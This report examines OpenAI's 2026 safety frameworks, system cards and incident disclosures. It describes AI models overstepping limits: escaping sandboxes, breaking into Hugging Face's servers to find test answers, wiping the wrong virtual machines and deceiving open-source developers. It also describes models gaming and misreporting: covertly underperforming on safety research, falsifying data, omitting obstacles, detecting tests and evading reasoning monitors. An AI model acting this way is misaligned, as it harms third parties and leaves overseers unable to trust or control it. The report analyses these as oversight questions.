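OpenAI has since moved closer to the critics' position on the law. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois had also passed frontier AI laws by October.

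### The Frontier Governance Framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy for its legal duties. It is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

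The new framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it. The other three areas have three tiers each. In cybersecurity, the second and third tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical.

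The safeguards are much less specific. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The new framework omits the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards during large-scale internal deployment. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A complaint like the one in February would therefore be harder to bring now. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what OpenAI says about managing catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk violating it by falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework.

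Gallagher had criticised Anthropic for a similar arrangement before OpenAI adopted its own. Anthropic kept its detailed safety policy voluntary and wrote a thinner one for SB 53. Separating the two policies is defensible, because a company may be more willing to make ambitious promises if it cannot be fined for missing them. But readers then need to know which promises are legally binding.

#### Model reports and the six-month review

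For each covered model, OpenAI documents its risk assessment and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report, a term from the EU code. OpenAI treats this report as equivalent to California's transparency report.

OpenAI says it will update the report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen after further training, a new use of the model within OpenAI's systems, or a serious incident. Every six months, it will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if:

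- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The review could catch changes that build up over several small updates, but OpenAI promises only to consider an update. The exception for an upcoming model avoids duplicate work, but people may keep using the older model for months, and OpenAI does not say what happens if the new release is delayed. A change like the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 would probably not lead to a new report.

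OpenAI also says it may run "lighter-touch" tests when it updates a model, to decide whether the model needs new safeguards or a new report. The framework doesn't give a more precise criterion for when a modified model needs a new report in California, although SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide.

#### What the public can see

| Document | Public access |
|---|---|
| Frontier Governance Framework | Published in full, but for the EU it is only a summary of OpenAI's safety framework |
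| California transparency report | Published by law, with possible redactions |
| EU model report | OpenAI promises to publish "details" of the assessments in system cards or other reports, not the report itself |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Confidential, and exempt from California's public records law |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Confidential, with anonymised, combined information published every year from 2027 |

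Under SB 53, OpenAI has to publish a report when it releases a frontier model to customers, but it doesn't have to publish one if only its own staff use the model. The public therefore gets the least information about internal deployment, the subject of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

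## What was reported about models used inside OpenAI, summer 2026

OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, but its staff may have been using that model, or a stronger one, for weeks by then. During that time, outsiders usually know nothing about the model's risks. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model played the main role in an attack on another company's systems. The public had never seen a safety report on that model.

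An earlier, less serious case had shown the gap. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. About two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused staff access to this model because it kept trying to get around its restrictions. In one test, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted them on a public website.

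OpenAI added monitoring that could pause a session, then restored limited access several weeks before it told the public about any of this. It described the failures frankly but did not give a preparedness determination for the model.

### What the two frameworks require

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers some agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and the model that disproved the conjecture probably qualified. For a model still in development, OpenAI chooses a checkpoint to assess only if its own forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. Because OpenAI promised to publish results only for "major deployments", it can decide that an internal model has reached a threshold and keep that private without clearly breaking the framework.

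The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does little to close this gap. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal use, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight, but does not list those cases. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, which does not cover models that stay inside the company.

### The two GPT-5.6 cards

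At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) at the general release.

| | Preview card, June 26 | Launch card, July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Treated as High, not Critical | The same |
| Safeguards judged sufficient for | "the preview period" | General availability |
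| Outside tests of hacking ability | Irregular | Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | Mentioned briefly | Separate sections on four private groups and the UK institute |

This was a clear improvement on deep research, whose first paying users waited 23 days for a card. OpenAI published what it had when the first customers got access, limited its conclusion about the safeguards to those customers, and added evidence before the wider release. The web version of the launch card also has a change log, and OpenAI dated a section it added in August.

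The main evidence against a Critical determination was the same in both cards. In a test called VulnLMP, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol look for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. Over several days, Sol found promising flaws and built parts of attacks, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was in judging which leads to pursue.

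The UK institute's results, which OpenAI added in July, were more worrying. Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. That is well short of Critical, which concerns hardened targets, so OpenAI had good reason to leave the determination unchanged. In its launch preview, OpenAI also warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

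The launch card also has some of the best public evidence on internal use. OpenAI recorded its staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of Sol, then had GPT-5.5 and the final Sol continue them from the same points. Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. In one real case, a staff member had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it wiped three others, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

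The UK institute reported a similar problem. When it gave Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. This information was useful to customers, but readers got it only because OpenAI was releasing the model.

### When OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

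The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission | No outside notice described |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop | No outside notice described |
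| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | JFrog, the maker of the software |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI had not yet noticed | Nobody; Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it then linked to the attack | Hugging Face, on July 20 |
| July 21 | Preliminary findings | The public |
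| August 26 | Results of the full investigation | The public |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, informing Hugging Face the day after the alert and the public a day later. But it had received its first warning about eight weeks before the public disclosure, and it resumed hacking tests on July 7, right after finding the compromised service.

The June alert is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the attack, responders had already worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

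In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July. It also called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon get it. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype that the company had deactivated. It also disclosed that the models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the incident and a few more during other tests.

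Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23 because the company was still investigating, and that OpenAI gave no date for its promised report. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

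OpenAI had good reasons to withhold some details in July, because the affected companies were still fixing flaws and the investigation had barely begun. Those reasons apply much less to the dates of its own earlier warnings, which would not have helped an attacker. The full report came 36 days after the first disclosure. The testing groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

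#### Gaps in internal monitoring

The August posts also revealed that OpenAI had been monitoring little of its internal testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on major training runs. It had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools, and on August 26 it confirmed that its monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the attack.

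According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did not add a rule about when it would tell the public about an internal model, and said only that it intended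 to share more of what it learned.

### Whether an internal model had already reached Critical

Days after the first disclosure, several critics argued that the research model had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

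Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the model had met this definition. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that, and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition also suggested that the model met it, because the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. When his group complained in February, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnson argued that this model plainly had it.

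Johnson acknowledged that it was unclear whether the flaws the model used covered "all severity levels", which might require, for example, deep control of a computer's operating system. The attack also involved only a few systems, while the first route to Critical requires "many". But both doubts concern only that route, and a model needs to meet just one of the routes to count as Critical.

The second route fits the incident better. The agents had a test to solve and chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the incident made clear that advanced models could discover and exploit "novel attack paths" in real-world systems.

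The best counterargument is that Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target. The agents got in partly with login details that users had left exposed, and the framework does not define "hardened". A company's production systems also differ from the browsers in VulnLMP, so the attack does not prove the model would have passed that test.

OpenAI could also make the less convincing argument that the definition concerns what one model can do, whereas many copies of the model had pooled their discoveries. Under the framework, OpenAI's tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, and an attacker could run many copies too.

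The public evidence makes it plausible that the second route was met, but does not prove it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this incident did not reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and repeated that it was conducting a thorough review. On July 28, it said it would take the results to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. On August 6, in the card for an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again treated the model as High. OpenAI's August 26 post, published after the investigation, contained no determination for the research model.

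The silence is more striking because OpenAI had meanwhile shown it could report on an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

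In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High rather than Critical. It did not say whether "previous models" included the research model, which it had described in July as "even more capable" than Sol. If OpenAI took precautions for Astra because it could not rule out Critical, it needed to explain how it had ruled out Critical for the research model, which had just broken into another company.

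By then, a Critical determination would have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI had already deactivated it. The determination matters more for judging the weeks before the attack, when OpenAI kept testing the model without the safeguards required at the Critical level. OpenAI had said in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

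## The first Critical determination and the system cards of autumn 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first time it had placed a model at that level. On September 3, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and published the system card.

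### Whether OpenAI met its own conditions

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's posts give the following sequence of events.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out Critical, listed new controls, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet them |
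| August 18 | Described the controls in more detail and said it would revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Announced the Critical determination and described the safeguards for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra with its system card |

OpenAI can argue that it specified the safeguards in time. The controls it listed on August 7 included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Any work that continued was already supposed to meet them.

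But some items on the list were still only planned. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they complied. Some training and testing of Astra continued in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's refusal to pause, but noted that neither company was stopping.

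OpenAI's actions are best described as a partial halt. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning does not change this, because OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face incident, and smaller-scale work continued afterwards. OpenAI says the large run resumed once the new requirements were in place, but the public learned of the resumption four days later. Whether a partial halt was enough depends on whether the duty began on August 7, when Critical became a possibility, or only when OpenAI made the determination. The framework has no formal category for a model that might be Critical.

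Neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch card mentions a new version of the framework, and both use version 2's definition of Critical. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under a policy it had expected to replace by then. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had not committed to replacing it. But version 2 had left the Critical safeguards to be specified later, so readers had no standard, published in advance, for checking the safeguards OpenAI chose.

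### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI relied most on Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reported these as successes, without qualification. OpenAI disclosed only in the system card that Astra had needed to adapt its first browser attack to the official version, and that Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

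Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the automated tests. Sol's ExploitBench score comes from The Next Web (2026), and the other figures come from the system card.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
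| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular: attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, average success | 59% | 27% |

Because Astra may have memorized some of the flaws in ExploitBench, OpenAI also built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. Sandbox Bench is useful because it measures whether a model can break the kind of software that helps to contain it. All but one of the flaws it includes were unknown to the software's makers.

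Irregular's tests were the only outside measurements of Astra's hacking ability in the card. OpenAI had said on August 7 that it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. Its card for GPT-5.6 had included hacking results from the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute's contribution to the Astra card covered the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it.

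OpenAI was less consistent about biology. In the summary of its determinations, it wrote that Astra "reaches" High in the biological and chemical category, but in the detailed section it treated the model as High only as a precaution. The safeguards are the same either way, but OpenAI claimed only in the summary that Astra has High capability.

### The safeguards and the case for release

OpenAI designed the safeguards to prevent Astra from carrying out attacks, either at a malicious user's direction or without being asked.

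OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, to guard against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also check its answers, and accounts that look risky get stricter rules. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for approved users, at first a small group of testers and later members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified security defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack for a known flaw by default, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Most customers should therefore not be able to use the ability that led to the Critical determination. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even when the work had nothing to do with security.

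Four private companies tried to get past these protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to obtain help with attacks, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, since it could have reported only the outside testers' results.

OpenAI added a monitor to guard against unauthorised actions by Astra. It reads the model's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, and can pause or end a task. The card discloses three limits. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some developer requests, it can send an alert but cannot stop the task. One older developer interface has no such monitoring.

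A second, more serious limit is that Astra's written reasoning had become a worse guide to its behaviour, because the model was better able to control that reasoning or do without it. When the UK institute asked Astra to follow a rule about how it wrote its reasoning, it complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also estimated that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

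OpenAI disclosed this decline prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published on launch day. *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, had presented monitoring of Astra's reasoning as a safeguard without mentioning that the reasoning had become less revealing.

#### How strong the alignment evidence was

OpenAI argued that it could still release Astra because the model was better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. When OpenAI had both models redo 54,218 real coding tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked a planted target outside its assignment, while Sol did in 55% of attempts.

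These are large differences, but Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. In the simulated coding work, it mentioned this in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained the result by excluding every task where either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is sensible, but it misses tasks where a model recognized the test without writing that down, so it is less reassuring for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

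The UK institute's test results were less favourable. It put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked third-party open-source projects, for example by inventing identities and making useful contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs. A more explicit prohibition reduced this to two of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute could not say whether Astra would do the same to real targets. OpenAI reported these results in the card but left them out of the seven-point summary, where it called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol".

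The outside testers had little time. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days, and could see its reasoning on two of them. By comparison, METR had 15 days for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI placed below High. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples contained signs that Astra had identified the situation as a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence in either direction. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's release for weeks to strengthen the safeguards, so it seems that it could have given Apollo more time.

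The case for the Critical determination was therefore much stronger than the case that Astra was safe to release. Successful attacks on real software are hard to explain away, while good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model often recognises that it is being tested.

#### Changes to the card

OpenAI revised the card several times in September and listed the changes at the top, which it had not done for most earlier cards. The launch version had reported the favourable results without warning that a test with no failures does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere. On September 9, OpenAI added that warning and an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training was complete. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about being graded.

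On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding a mistake in how it had set up the tests, and added an appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The list of changes is an improvement on the unmarked edits of earlier years, but it omits the old health scores and the deleted chart, so readers still need a saved copy of the earlier version to see how much difference a correction made.

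### Incident reports and their deadlines

The day after Astra's launch, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence of an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. It promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

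Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. He thought voluntary disclosure had limits and wanted the laws expanded. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, asking it to answer questions about its monitoring and agents by September 24. He accused the company of changes that would make similar investigations harder and called for mandatory independent audits.

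OpenAI published the framework on September 16, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) described models hiding mistakes and making up data. Another of the six reports concerned an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

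OpenAI set targets of six and twelve business days for future incidents. Meeting them would be a great improvement, since the oldest of the first six cases could have waited almost six months. Twelve business days is also close to SB 53's 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, though reports under that law stay confidential.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is a voluntary policy, and missing a target under it carries no fine. OpenAI also decides which behaviour qualifies. An incident report does not replace a preparedness determination, because it can describe what a model did on one occasion without stating whether the model has reached High or Critical. OpenAI left that question open about the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

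### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that never launched

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. System cards normally accompany a launch, and SB 53 and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework both tie publication to deployment. OpenAI could therefore cancel a model and keep its test results private, even if those results were the reason for cancelling it.

The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card has an entry about dots dated the next day, September 29. No entry up to and including that one mentions GPT-6.1 Astra.

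In November, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it was "deploying externally" that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an earlier, unreleased model had also reached High. GPT-6.1 Astra is an obvious candidate, but the wording alone is not evidence that it reached High. OpenAI could have settled this by saying whether any internal model had met the threshold before.

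### The GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. Like the September card, it has a change log and a separate section on internal deployment. In that section, OpenAI disclosed that staff were already using the models under controls similar to those for customers. The table shows how the determinations changed over the autumn.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
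|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 17 | Critical | High | Below High |

Two of these changes are important. The cheaper Sol line went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in eight weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement.

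The public had little warning of the second change. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below High without publishing the threshold for its main debugging test, so readers could not tell how close the model was to High.

In the card's opening summary, OpenAI also listed several ways the new models were worse. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

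#### Mowshowitz's criticisms

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting the High determination "rather than dodging" and for reporting the weaker jailbreak resistance plainly. His complaints were mostly about what OpenAI concluded from its results and what it planned to do about them.

He objected to OpenAI taking comfort from alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's. He expects that as models improve, tests will become more misleading and people will give the models harder tasks, so a constant score would mean that safety is falling behind. His warning about how to read the scores is fair, but it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse than its predecessor. If a model recognises more of its tests, a similar score is weaker evidence than before, and the model's actual behaviour could have improved or worsened.

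He had a similar worry about biology. He doubted that the models should be rated Critical there, but he was not confident, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

He was harsher about monitoring. He wrote that OpenAI did not seem to have any plan to stop its models from getting better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, and that such monitoring was already of little use where it mattered, or soon would be. He accepted that monitors that also see a model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

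"No plan" is too strong. In the September card, OpenAI said it was investigating why Astra could control its reasoning so well and whether it could reverse this in later models. It was also studying monitors that use a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning, and it promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. But his criticism is right about the limit, which OpenAI did not specify. When GPT-6.2 Astra turned out to be better at evasion in some tests, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had come close to its limit, or had one precise enough to reach.

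### Findings published after the GPT-6 Astra launch

Readers can check how complete the launch card was against two later reports, one from OpenAI on Astra's conduct and one from the UK AI Security Institute on Astra's hacking ability.

#### Covert underperformance on safety research

On November 4, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI linked Astra's worse performance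 to its ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases.

The launch card contained no such comparison, and its most relevant result suggested the opposite. The UK institute had found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, and Astra very rarely refused to help with such research. That finding can be correct and still miss the problem, because a test for sabotage checks for harmful acts and would not detect a model that quietly gives up. Apollo had come closer to detecting the problem in a simulated study of AI welfare, where Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned. This looked like an improvement on Sol, which had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

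OpenAI had, however, correctly warned in the card that a monitor with access only to a model's actions could hardly tell deliberate underperformance in safety research from lack of ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of its production monitoring caught 2.1% of the cases. In November, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed the unprompted underperformance.

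The card disclosed that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, but not that it did so unprompted. Whether OpenAI could have disclosed the unprompted underperformance in September depends on when staff first noticed it. OpenAI could at least have run the matched comparison before launch, since it had already identified safety research as an area where underperformance would be hard to detect.

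The finding also bears on one of the September determinations. The debugging test that OpenAI used for AI self-improvement included six tasks on alignment auditing, in which the model had to find misbehaviour by other models or faulty training environments. If Astra held back on any of these tasks, and they counted towards its score, the score was too low. There is no evidence that this happened, and without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher score would have changed the determination.

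#### The UK institute's hacking tests

On December 1, the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Its testers had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without help in every run that finished, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

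The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real attack on a well-run company would be harder, and an ordinary customer would first have to get past the refusals and classifiers. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

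The launch card's determination therefore held up, but the card had given readers less reason to expect this particular result. OpenAI's strongest evidence, from the browser and the operating system, concerned the first route to Critical, building attacks on unknown flaws. For the second route, carrying out a whole novel attack, OpenAI had Irregular's long attack scenarios, but Irregular had also reported no success against fully hardened targets. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Astra still could not breach a well-protected network.

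The card suggests that the UK institute had not yet run its hacking tests when OpenAI released the model. The institute had found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated attacks, and warned that this could undermine the monitoring it intended to use "during cyber evaluations". Customers had the model for 89 days before the public saw the test results, whereas the institute's results for GPT-5.6 came out with that model's general release.
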